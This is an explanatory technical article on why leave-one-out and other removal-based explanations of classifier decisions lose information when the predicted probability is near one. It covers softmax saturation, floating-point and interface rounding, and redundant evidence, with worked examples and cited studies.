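# Why explanations of classifier decisions degrade when the predicted probability is near one

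## What does an explainer measure when it removes part of an input?

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "tumour" or "healthy" for a brain scan. Most classifiers also return a probability for each class, but no reason for the choice. Researchers therefore write explainers, programs that run the classifier on altered copies of the input and compare the outputs to work out which parts the decision depends on. Many explainers alter the input by removing parts of it. If the probability of "positive" falls sharply when the word "superb" is removed from a review, that word mattered to the decision.

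When the predicted class has a probability near one, removing any single part of the input often barely changes that probability, so every part looks equally unimportant. The conversion of scores into probabilities may have flattened a real change in the evidence, the input may hold several pieces of evidence that each suffice, or the classifier may hardly depend on the input at all. How often confident decisions have worse explanations is a separate question. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) compared confidence with explanation quality in four configurations of a text classifier and found a weak to moderate correlation whose sign varied.

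### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

A classifier with $K$ classes first computes an unbounded score for each class, the logit $z_j$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{z_l}}$$

Some classifiers divide every logit by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax; the formula here sets it to one. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. For any two classes $j$ and $k$, $p_j/p_k = e^{z_j - z_k}$.

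The log-odds of the predicted class $c$ are $\ln\big(p_c/(1-p_c)\big)$. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2, 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.999 to 6.9. Log-odds have no upper limit. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the runner-up $r$, which equals $\ln(p_c/p_r)$. The decision changes when the margin falls below zero.

With two classes, the log-odds and the margin are equal. With more, they differ because the log-odds compare the predicted class with all its rivals combined, while the margin compares it with only the strongest one. With $K$ classes, the log-odds can be lower than the margin by as much as $\ln(K-1)$. For example, if three classes have probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the first wins with a margin of 0.29, but its log-odds are −0.41. Negative log-odds alone therefore do not show that a decision has changed.

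### The leave-one-out score

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, went through 26 existing explanation methods and showed that three choices pin each of them down: how to remove elements (words, sentences, image patches), which output of the model to watch, and how to condense the results into something a person can read. The simplest way to condense them is the leave-one-out score, also called occlusion:

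$$\phi_i = v(x) - v(x \setminus i)$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, $x \setminus i$ is the input without element $i$, and $v$ is the chosen output. A positive score means that the element supported the decision when all the other elements were present. Scoring every element of an input with $n$ elements takes $n+1$ queries. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) computes the score for single words, and *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) computes it for larger units such as sentences and table rows. Both use the probability of the predicted class as $v$.

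Nothing in the formula forces that choice. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports scores for deleted sentences based on the log-probability of the correct option, which asks something slightly different: where the model is wrong, such a score shows what supports the right answer and not what supports the given one. Brom and Weigang use the probability in one experiment and the log-odds in another, and they switch to the log-ratio between the decided option and the runner-up when they want to compare two options. One can also measure how far the whole distribution moves. The total-variation distance does this by adding up the absolute changes in all the probabilities and halving the sum:

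$$D_{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - p'_k|$$

Delaunay uses it to measure how much an answer changes when the request also contains a second question, but it works just as well for an input before and after part of it is removed.

Suppose that deleting one sentence moves a three-option answer from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.35, 0.05). The sentence then has five different scores:

| Output compared | Before | After | Score of the sentence |
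|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability | −0.36 | −0.51 | 0.15 |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Margin | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Total-variation distance | | | 0.15 |

The rows have different units, so their values are not comparable. Two outputs can also rank the same elements differently. In this case the margin fell steeply because the runner-up gained more than the predicted class lost. If the deletion had only moved probability from one losing class to the other, the first three scores would all be zero, but the total-variation distance would not. That distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an element supported or opposed the decision. The margin directly measures how close a decision is to changing.

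### Ways of taking an element out

Most classifiers need a complete input, so an explainer has to define what "without element $i$" means. It can delete a word and close the gap, or replace the element with a neutral placeholder, such as a mask symbol in a text or a grey patch in an image. It can also substitute other content, such as an unrelated word or a patch from an image generator, or average the output over many such substitutes. Covert and colleagues ask that the output no longer depend in any way on the removed content. Blurring an image does not achieve this, because a large shape such as a mountain is still visible.

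The choice matters because the altered inputs are often unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier can react to that strangeness instead of to the missing information. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example with a brain scan. The classifier predicts "tumor" on the clean image and also when only some of the relevant patches remain. But blacking out irrelevant patches changes the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumor is still fully visible. An explainer that relied on this change would attribute the tumor prediction to the irrelevant patches. This effect is usually called missingness bias. Researchers measure it over a whole dataset, as the divergence between the classifier's predicted class frequencies on altered and clean inputs.

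Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias grows with the share of the input that is missing. If it takes many removals to change a confident decision, the change may occur on an input so altered that the classifier's answer means little. Their remedy takes little computation. They apply a linear correction to the logits, fitted so that answers on altered inputs agree with answers on the clean ones. Older remedies retrain the model or change its architecture.

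For text, the default is usually deletion. Delaunay prefers it because it keeps the text fairly natural, whereas many language models were pretrained without a mask symbol. In a side experiment, replacing the top-ranked words with mask symbols lowered the probability less than deleting them did. Brom and Weigang also delete words, and they check their results with a second operator that swaps each removed word for an unrelated one. A finding that holds under both operators is less likely to be an artefact of deletion.

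### Attributions and counterfactual sets

Attributions, such as leave-one-out scores, assign each element a number for how much it matters. The Shapley value is another attribution, defined as an element's average effect over all the orders in which the elements could be added. A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have to be different for the decision to change.

*A Comparison of Instance-Level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) compares an attribution with a counterfactual explanation, using a classifier that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. The classifier labels a user called Sam "male". The attribution is a ranked list of Sam's films, each with a weight. The counterfactual explanation is that the label would no longer be "male" if *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission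 Impossible* were removed from Sam's list. Choosing the films with the highest weights can work as a heuristic for finding a counterfactual explanation, but the paper cites earlier work showing that a high weight is neither necessary nor sufficient for a film to be part of one.

*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) introduced this kind of removal-based counterfactual to tell advertisers why a program had judged a web page objectionable. Martens and Provost objected that an attribution vector with thousands of non-zero scores is hard to read, and that even the highest scores do not show which combination of words led to the decision. In one of their examples, a page is no longer classified as adult content once six words are removed, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult".

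Write $C(x)$ for the class that the classifier predicts. A set $E$ of elements is a counterfactual set if removing all of them changes the class:

$$C(x \setminus E) \neq C(x)$$

A counterfactual set $E$ is minimal if no proper subset of it also changes the class. Martens and Provost include this condition in their definition of an explanation. The set is smallest if no other counterfactual set has fewer elements. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set is not always smallest. For example, three words might add 3, 1.5 and 1.5 to a margin that would be −4 without them, bringing it to 2. Removing the strongest word takes the margin to −1, so that word alone is a smallest counterfactual set. Removing either weaker word leaves the margin at 0.5, which doesn't change the class, but removing both takes it to −1. The two weaker words are therefore a minimal set but not a smallest one. People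 shown different sets would get rather different ideas of what the decision rested on.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals that change a value instead of removing it. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have made the loan at £45,000. They look for the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that produces a different outcome, though they add that several varied counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one. Removal makes little sense for an income, but it is the obvious change for a document because a text without one of its words is still a text.

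### Typed decision models

Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from a new class of classifier built on language models. A program sends such a model a text, a question and a list of options, for example a customer's message, the question of who should handle it, and the options "billing", "technical" and "refund". The model returns a probability for every option in a single pass and writes no text. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, give both names in use, typed decision models and System One models. They distinguish these models from language models constrained to answer in a fixed format, because the constraint guarantees a valid answer but does not produce a calibrated probability, which is one that matches how often the answer is right.

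*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that TypeSafe AI released the first of these models, Jev, in September 2026. Jev is available only through a paid interface, but several models with open weights followed, including Laya, Tev1 and Clef. Cheng and colleagues describe two ways to build such a model. A developer can prompt an ordinary language model and apply the softmax only to the logits of the permitted answers, or train the model further as a classifier. Both methods end with the softmax above, so the softmax affects small changes in evidence the same way in these models.

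These models are useful for studying confident decisions because they make so many. Delaunay notes that the top probability often exceeds 0.95. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and Brom and Weigang found that it gave one option exactly 1.00 in about three quarters of its answers.

Typed decision models also answer quickly, which helps because removal-based explanations need many queries. The fastest model in Delaunay's audit answered in 23 milliseconds and the slowest in about 830, while a small language model that wrote out its reasoning first took 18 to 29 seconds. Writing the reasoning accounts for the difference, since the same language model took about as long to produce a single token as a typed decision model of the same size took to answer. On the faster models, an explanation from 512 altered copies of an input took under a minute. Brom and Weigang divided each short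 text into at most eight units, which leaves at most 256 possible subsets. They could then query every subset, for about US$0.0006 per Jev decision, and compute exact values where others rely on samples.

Repeatability also matters when the effects are small. Delaunay's local models returned identical outputs for identical requests, so even a drop of 0.001 was a real effect of the removal. Jev is less consistent. When Brom and Weigang repeated their questions, only about 95% of its probabilities stayed within 0.01. This variation, together with the rounding, hides the changes an explainer needs to detect when the probability is near one.

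### Example A

Researchers rarely know in advance how much a real model relies on each word, so Example A uses an invented two-class classifier. It reads a film review and responds to four words. It starts from log-odds of zero for "positive" and adds a fixed amount for each word present: 4 for "superb", 3 for "moving", 2.5 for "funny" and −0.5 for "long".

$$4 + 3 + 2.5 - 0.5 = 9, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-9}} \approx 0.99988$$

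The words do not interact, so deleting one subtracts exactly its own contribution from the log-odds. In the sum, "superb" counts most and "long" counts slightly against the decision. Suppose an explainer cannot see the sum and can only delete one word at a time and read the new probability.

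## How does a probability near one hide a change in the evidence?

When an explainer deletes "superb" from the review in Example A, the log-odds fall from 9 to 5, so nearly half of the evidence for "positive" is gone. The probability falls only from 0.99988 to 0.9933. An explainer that scores words by the change in probability therefore gives the most important word in the review a score of 0.0066.

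### The slope of the curve

Let $\ell$ stand for the log-odds of the predicted class. The probability and its slope are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\ell} = \frac{e^{-\ell}}{(1+e^{-\ell})^2} = p(1-p)$$

The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.0001 at 0.9999, so a small change in the evidence moves the probability about 2,500 times as far at 0.5 as at 0.9999.

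Both formulas hold for any number of classes. In terms of the logits, the log-odds of the predicted class $c$ are

$$\ell = z_c - \ln \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$$

Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calls this quantity the margin, but it counts all the rivals and not only the runner-up. Maaz also gives the derivatives for the separate logits:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j} = -p_c\,p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

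A rival's probability $p_j$ is at most $1-p_c$, so raising its logit reduces $p_c$ no more than lowering the predicted class's logit by the same amount. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the probabilities move at most half as far as the logits when both distances are measured in the same standard norm. The limit is far lower when the top probability is near one. At 0.99, the derivatives show that a small change in the logits moves the probabilities by at most $2p(1-p)$, or about 0.02, per unit of logit change.

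The slope only describes small changes, and deleting a word is often a large one. If a removal takes away $d$ units of log-odds, the exact loss of probability is

$$p - p' = \frac{p(1-p)(e^{d}-1)}{p + (1-p)e^{d}}$$

When the probability stays near one, the score is roughly $(1-p)(e^{d}-1)$. The factor $1-p$ shrinks all the scores of an input by the same proportion, and the factor $e^{d}-1$ exaggerates the differences between them. In Example A, "superb" carries 1.6 times as much evidence as "funny", but its score is 4.8 times as large. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would therefore not restore the proportions of the evidence.

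| Word removed | Log-odds after | Probability after | Loss of probability | Probability after, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 5.0 | 0.99331 | 0.0066 | 0.99 |
| moving | 6.0 | 0.99753 | 0.0023 | 1.00 |
| funny | 6.5 | 0.99850 | 0.0014 | 1.00 |
| long | 9.5 | 0.99993 | −0.00005 | 1.00 |

The score also depends heavily on what else the review contains. Without "moving" and "funny", the log-odds start at 3.5, and deleting "superb" lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.38. The word contributes 4 units in both reviews, but its score is about 90 times as large in the second. Delaunay gives a less extreme example, in which the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8 and the probability falls from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 in log-odds could take a less confident classifier from 0.70 to 0.30, which would reverse its decision.

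### Small scores in the right order

Compression alone does not reorder leave-one-out scores. The probability always rises when the log-odds rise, so in exact arithmetic both scales rank the single removals of an input identically. Delaunay describes a stroke case in which a model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. Removing any single word changed that probability by less than 0.01. "Minutes" scored 0.008, "droop" 0.007 and "glasses" 0.005, which are effects of roughly 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in log-odds. Compression explains why the scores look negligible, but not why "glasses" scores so close to "droop", a stroke symptom. Delaunay attributes that closeness to redundant evidence.

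The guarantee about order holds only when a single element is removed. Some attribution methods average an element's effect over many partial inputs, which mixes changes from the flat part of the curve with changes from the steep part. Gradient methods can also produce different rankings on different scales. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) used input gradients to rank the words of a prompt by their influence on one generated token. The ranking for the token's probability had a Spearman correlation of only 0.47 with the ranking for its log-probability, where 1 would mean the same order.

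### Log-probabilities and distances between distributions

Taking the logarithm of the probability does not undo the compression, because the slope of $\ln p$ with respect to the log-odds is $1-p$, which also goes to zero as $p$ approaches one. Deleting "superb" lowers the log-probability by 0.0066, which matches the drop in probability to four decimal places.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, encountered the factor $1-p$ when tracing a language model's answers to the training documents behind them. The usual methods use gradients of the log-probability, where this factor nearly erases the contribution of words that the model predicts confidently. In one example, a document that contained the relevant fact ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with log-probability and first with log-odds. The same algebra applies when scoring parts of an input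 instead of training documents.

Comparing the full distributions does not help much either. With two classes, the total-variation distance equals the absolute change in probability, so for "superb" it is again 0.0066. With more classes, the distance can also reflect shifts among the other classes. But if the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.99 both before and after a removal, the other classes share at most 0.01, so the distance cannot exceed 0.01.

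The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure, adds up the log-ratios of the probabilities before and after the removal:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{k} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

The divergence weights each log-ratio by the probability of the class, so a large relative change in the probability of an unlikely class adds little to the total. For a small change $\delta$ in the log-odds of a two-class decision, the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\delta^2$, where $p(1-p)$ is again the slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds. Deleting "superb" gives a divergence of 0.0061, or 0.020 with the two distributions exchanged.

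Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, also changes little with the evidence when the top probability is near one. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes how this affects conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible classes instead of one. Once the top probability passes about 0.99, two inputs get practically the same score even if one is ten times as far from the decision boundary as the other.

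The softmax preserves the evidence in all of these cases. In Example A, removing "superb" raises the probability of "negative" from 0.00012 to 0.0067, a 54-fold increase. The log-odds equal $\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, and when $p$ is near one, almost all of their value comes from the second term. Anyone who has $1-p$ to enough digits can therefore recover the full change of 4 units in the log-odds.

### When the computer returns exactly one

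Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can wipe out the remainder. Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all the others to avoid overflow. The predicted class then contributes exactly 1 to the denominator of the softmax and the rivals together contribute $e^{-\ell}$, so the program has to compute $1 + e^{-\ell}$. In a format with $b$ significant bits, the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{1-b}$, and an addition of less than half that gap disappears. Maaz derives from this that the computed probability is exactly 1 whenever

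$$\ell > b \ln 2$$

The log-odds threshold is 36.7 in double precision (53 bits), 16.6 in single precision (24 bits) and 5.5 in bfloat16 (8 bits), a compact format common in machine learning. Example A has log-odds of 9. A softmax computed entirely in bfloat16 would return 1 for the whole review, for the review without "moving" and for the review without "funny".

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, point out that this precision is uneven. Single precision can hold values near zero as small as about $10^{-38}$, but a value below about $10^{-7}$ is lost when a program adds it to 1. In their example, the logits are 9, −9 and −9, which gives log-odds of about 17.3. The standard code returns a log-probability of exactly zero, while the true value is about $-3 \times 10^{-8}$. The probabilities of the other two classes stay accurate because the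 program computes them near zero and the rounding affects only the denominator. The proposed fix keeps the sum for the other classes separate instead of adding it to 1 first, which makes the log-probability accurate. It can do little for the probability itself, because single precision has no number between 0.99999994 and 1.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), which aimed to repair training, described how the training loss becomes exactly zero when one logit is far above the rest, and named the effect softmax collapse. The single-precision limit matters for an explainer only in extreme cases, but these do occur. Brom and Weigang trained a model on texts in which an invented word always came with the same label, and that word alone then pushed the probability to 1 in single precision.

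### Interfaces that round to two decimals

Rounding by an interface, such as Jev's rounding to two decimals, takes effect much earlier. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) examined 495,943 of Jev's responses. Among the questions that ask for a choice or a rating, 14.8% of the probabilities were exactly zero, and the paper infers that each zero stands for any value below 0.005. This rounding removes the small remainder that held the evidence. Changing the temperature later cannot recover it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and stays so after any rescaling.

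A rounded probability only limits the log-odds to a range, which widens quickly towards the top:

| Returned probability | True probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.495 to 0.505 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.895 to 0.905 | 2.14 to 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 to 0.995 | 4.18 to 5.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.995 or more | 5.29 or more |

Statisticians call the last row censored because its reading gives only a lower limit. Jev's rounded probabilities nearly always sum to 1.00, which *JEV versus LLMs* attributes to an adjustment after rounding. Such an adjustment could occasionally turn a true value just below 0.995 into 1.00, so the ranges may be slightly too narrow.

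Jev's inconsistency between calls adds to the problem. In the same data, repeating an identical request within one run changed the probabilities of choice questions by 0.0061 on average, and repeating it about 47 minutes later changed them by an average of 0.0120. Those averages include both confident and uncertain answers, but they are about as large as the score of "superb".

Brom and Weigang measured how much information an explainer can still get through such an interface. They used 1,000 short user requests in Portuguese and 1,000 in English, each with five possible intents, and queried two versions of Jev on every subset of each request's units. Depending on version and language, Jev returned a probability of 1.00 for 71% to 79% of the full requests.

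For each unit they worked out which leave-one-out effects on the log-odds were compatible with the rounded answers. Let $[a, b]$ be the range of log-odds for the full input and $[a_i, b_i]$ the range without unit $i$. The effect $W_i$ then satisfies

$$a - b_i \;\le\; W_i \;\le\; b - a_i$$

Suppose probabilities are rounded to two decimals and the effect of a change in the evidence is measured as the drop in natural log-odds. If the probability falls from 0.93 to 0.90, the effect is between 0.26 and 0.52. If it falls from 1.00 to 0.97, the effect is at least 1.63 and has no upper limit. If the rounded probability is 1.00 both times, the effect could be any number, positive or negative.

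Most units (58% to 67%) had no finite bound, and only 19% to 25% had both an upper and a lower one. In 60% to 70% of the decisions, at least one unit was certain to lower the log-odds when removed, but Brom and Weigang could identify the most relevant unit in only 17% to 21% of the decisions.

That last figure may be too low. It is just below the share of requests that returned a probability below 1.00, which was 21% to 29%. When the probability for the full input is reported as 1.00, no unit's effect has an upper limit, so comparing the separate intervals can never identify the largest effect. But suppose the probability is 0.60 without one unit and 0.95 without another. The unknown log-odds of the full input contribute equally to both effects and cancel when the two are compared, so the first unit certainly matters more, even though its effect has no upper limit.

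When most single-unit removals leave the probability reading at 1.00, the readings can't rank those units by importance. Brom and Weigang report that the leave-one-out effects on Jev's probabilities were exactly zero for most units, so an arbitrary tie-break decided their ranking. Removing units in the resulting order lowered the log-odds faster than 71% to 75% of all possible orders did, compared with an average of 50% for a random order.

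### Intervals that miss the true effect

A statistical model might estimate the information lost to rounding. Brom and Weigang assumed that the log-odds are roughly a sum of contributions from single units and pairs of units. They treated each rounded probability as a range and computed 90% intervals for the effects, which should contain the true effect nine times in ten. Nobody outside the vendor knows Jev's unrounded probabilities, so Brom and Weigang tested the method on the open model Laya, rounding its probabilities in the same way. Using Laya assumes that the failure is caused by the rounding and not by something peculiar to one model.

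| Method, on rounded probabilities | Effect | Portuguese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with units and pairs | Leave-one-out | 58.8% | 55.4% |
| Model with units and pairs | Shapley value | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| KernelSHAP with error estimates | Shapley value | 59.2% | 63.2% |
| BayesSHAP, on its own probability scale | Shapley value | 30.7% | 33.3% |

Each percentage is the share of true effects that fell inside the 90% intervals. KernelSHAP and BayesSHAP are published methods that estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. The KernelSHAP result is the clearest evidence against rounding, because it covered about 90% of the true values when the probabilities were not rounded.

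The evidence from the model with units and pairs is more mixed. On artificial data that matched its assumptions, its intervals covered 90.3% of the true effects, and 88.3% when the probabilities for half of the subsets rounded to 1.00, so the computation was sound. When the artificial effects resembled those of real requests, coverage fell to 81%, and to between 72% and 74% if the probability for the full input rounded to 1.00. The model also did badly in a test on unrounded probabilities from random subsets, where its intervals covered only 48.5% and 58.5% of the leave-one-out effects. Its assumptions must be partly wrong for real decisions, and rounding cannot explain all of its failures.

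### Why more queries do not settle it

Even careful analysis cannot determine the size of an effect from censored readings alone. Two classifiers might both return 1.00 for a text with and without a certain word, even though removing the word lowers the log-odds from 9 to 5.5 in the first and from 6 to 5.9 in the second. The effects are 3.5 and 0.1, but the readings are identical, so they fit both explanations equally well. A Bayesian interval for the effect then depends mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions about how large effects usually are. Repeating the query adds no information if it returns 1.00 again.

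Other subsets of the words can help if they bring the probability well below one. In Example A, the classifier gives the review a probability of 0.88 without "superb" and "moving", and 0.38 when "funny" is also removed. Allowing for rounding, the effect of "funny" must then lie between 2.41 and 2.55, close to the true 2.5. This works because each word in Example A adds the same amount whatever else the review contains. A real classifier may rely on "funny" only when the stronger words are missing, and then the measurement would not give the effect of deleting "funny" from the full review.

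## Why can removing one element leave even the log-odds unchanged?

Some classifiers rely on a phrase only when another phrase is missing. Example R is an invented classifier of this kind. It reads a customer's message and decides whether the customer wants a refund. The message contains the phrases "my money back" and "please refund me". Let $a$ be 1 if the first phrase is present and 0 if not, and let $b$ do the same for the second. The log-odds for "refund" are

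$$\ell = -3 + 8\max(a, b)$$

Suppose a classifier's log-odds are 5 if a message contains either or both of two phrases, and −3 if it contains neither. If the message contains both, deleting one leaves the log-odds at 5 and the probability at 0.993. Deleting both lowers the log-odds to −3 and the probability to 0.047, which changes the decision.

Each phrase therefore has a leave-one-out score of exactly zero, whether the explainer compares probabilities, log-probabilities, log-odds or margins. In Example A, the log-odds showed 4 units of evidence that were hard to see in the probability. In Example R, changing the scale or adding decimal places cannot help, because the classifier's output stays the same when any one phrase is removed.

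### Three reasons for a score near zero

An element that looks relevant to a reader can score near zero because of output saturation, because of redundant evidence, or because the decision hardly depends on the input. Here are three invented classifiers that read the same two phrases, with log-odds first and probabilities in brackets:

| Cause | Both phrases present | One removed | Both removed |
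|---|---|---|---|
| Output saturation | 9 (0.9999) | 5 (0.993) | 1 (0.73) |
| Redundant evidence (Example R) | 5 (0.993) | 5 (0.993) | −3 (0.047) |
| Little dependence on the input | 5 (0.993) | 4.9 (0.993) | 4.8 (0.992) |

The classifier in the last row would predict "refund" for almost any message, perhaps because nearly all its training messages asked for one. The low scores in that row are correct because the classifier barely uses the phrases, even though they look important to a person.

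The causes can also combine. Suppose each phrase adds 8 units to a starting value of −3, so the log-odds are 13 with both phrases and 5 with one. The evidence is redundant because either phrase alone secures the decision, but deleting one still lowers the log-odds by 8. After the softmax, that loss appears only as a fall in probability from 0.999998 to 0.993. Unlike in Example R, the second phrase adds to the log-odds when the first is already present. Real classifiers can lie anywhere between these two cases. Delaunay's stroke case probably does, since deleting "droop" moved the log-odds by about 0.4 while other symptoms remained.

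Redundancy can also occur when the probability is far from one. If Example R had log-odds of 0.5 instead of 5 with either phrase present, the probability would be 0.62 and both scores would still be zero. Explanations of some uncertain decisions should therefore have the same defect.

### Two zebras in one image

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, described this problem for image classifiers and called it model saturation. By their definition, several features support a class, and removing some of them does not change the output. Despite the name, this is redundant evidence and not the flattening that the softmax causes. Their smallest example has three features that are each 0 or 1, and a classifier that returns

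$$p(c \mid x) = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$$

For the input (1, 1, 0) the probability is 1. If an explainer removes only $x_1$, the maximum is still 1 because of $x_2$, whatever value replaces $x_1$. Removing only $x_2$ has no effect either, because $x_1$ is still 1. All three features therefore score zero, and the scores don't distinguish the two that support the decision from the one that does not. The formula contains no softmax, so compression cannot be the reason for these zero scores.

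Gu and Tresp then took a photograph of two zebras and made three altered copies, one without a zebra's head and two without part of a body. Five image networks gave these probabilities for "zebra":

| Network | Whole image | Head removed | Part of the body removed | Another part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| VGG16 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
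| Inception V3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

The largest drop is 0.0094, and in four cases the probability rose. Filling the gaps with random noise led to the same conclusion.

We cannot tell from the probabilities alone which cause is responsible. VGG16 had a real loss of evidence, about 1.6 units of log-odds, but the softmax turned it into a drop in probability from only 0.9999 to 0.9995. For AlexNet and Inception V3, four decimals are too few to rule out a change of a whole unit. The results for ResNet and DenseNet are more informative because their probabilities are a little lower. Their log-odds started at about 6.5 and 3.9, and no removal lowered either by more than about half a unit. Stripes elsewhere in the picture seem to have been enough to support the classification.

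Gu and Tresp also tested whether the softmax was responsible by comparing the correct class's logits instead of its probabilities. They report that the problem persisted in some networks, including Inception V3 and ResNet. The test is imperfect because removing an element can leave the correct class's logit unchanged but shift the logits of other classes, which would change the log-odds. Still, it is early evidence that a better output scale does not fully solve the problem.

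Redundancy can also make irrelevant elements rank highest. Gu and Tresp examined a removal method that marked the grass as relevant in a photograph of a tiger. They suspect that removing a piece of the tiger barely changed the output because the rest of the animal was still visible, while removing some grass happened to cause a small drop. When the elements that matter all score zero, small accidental effects like this decide the order. Gu and Tresp instead proposed a method that scores a patch using its surroundings.

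### "But for this, would it have happened?"

Lawyers and philosophers know the same difficulty from the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The leave-one-out score applies this test to each element of an input. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses a standard example in which lightning and an arsonist set fire to a forest at the same time, and either fire alone would have burned it down. Removing just one of them would not have saved the forest, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause.

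Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) explains that passing the but-for test is sufficient but not necessary for being a cause. The test also fails under preemption, where one cause produces the outcome but a backup would have produced it otherwise.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation handles such cases by allowing other facts to be changed before testing whether the outcome depends on a possible cause. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) applies it to two arsonists who each light a match, when one match is enough to burn the forest. If the second match had stayed unlit, the fire would depend on the first, so the first match counts as a cause, and the same argument works for the second. The definition also requires that the forest still burns when the first match is lit and the second is not. In Example R, this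 means deleting one phrase and then measuring the effect of the other, which now changes the log-odds by 8.

A later, stricter version of the definition lets the analyst hold other facts only as they actually were. Both matches were lit, so the analyst can no longer suppose that the second was unlit. Under this version, *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* finds that the lightning and the arsonist form one joint cause and that neither is a cause alone. In Example R, the joint cause is the pair of phrases, which is also the example's only minimal counterfactual set.

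To grade causes instead of only listing them, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a degree of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives it as

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on the candidate cause. If someone wins a vote 6–5, every supporter could have reversed the result, so $N$ is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Each phrase in Example R has a responsibility of 1/2, and a word that the classifier ignores has none. The leave-one-out score is zero for all of them.

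Responsibility depends on which changes are allowed. Deleting a word is like having a voter drop out, not switch sides. If voters in the 11–0 election could only drop out, and a tie elected nobody, ten would have to leave before the remaining vote decided the result. Each voter's responsibility would then be 1/11. Responsibility also ignores the size of an effect. When a decision is very close, a word that contributes only 0.1 to the log-odds can have a responsibility of 1.

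### Texts that survive the loss of any word

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) describe a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that labels the film-review sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." as positive. When they removed one word at a time, the classifier labeled all seven shortened sentences positive with a confidence of 1.0. Even without "entertaining", the rest still reads like praise. But a confidence of 1.0 gives little information about the log-odds, so the example is consistent with output saturation as well as redundancy.

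They also measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost on three datasets after deletions of tokens (words or pieces of words). SST contains film reviews, e-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and MultiRC asks questions about a paragraph.

| Dataset | Tokens per text | Accuracy on full texts | Points lost, one token deleted | Points lost, about half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
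| SST | 20 | 87.83% | 3.52 | 16.38 |
| e-SNLI | 24 | 90.92% | 4.92 | 25.74 |
| MultiRC | 299 | 69.10% | 1.10 | 17.85 |

Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so a changed decision would show up here even where the probability curve is flat. The figures show that a single token rarely determines the predicted class, especially in long texts, but they don't prove that the texts contain duplicated evidence. Example A also keeps its predicted class after any single deletion, simply because its other words outweigh the missing one.

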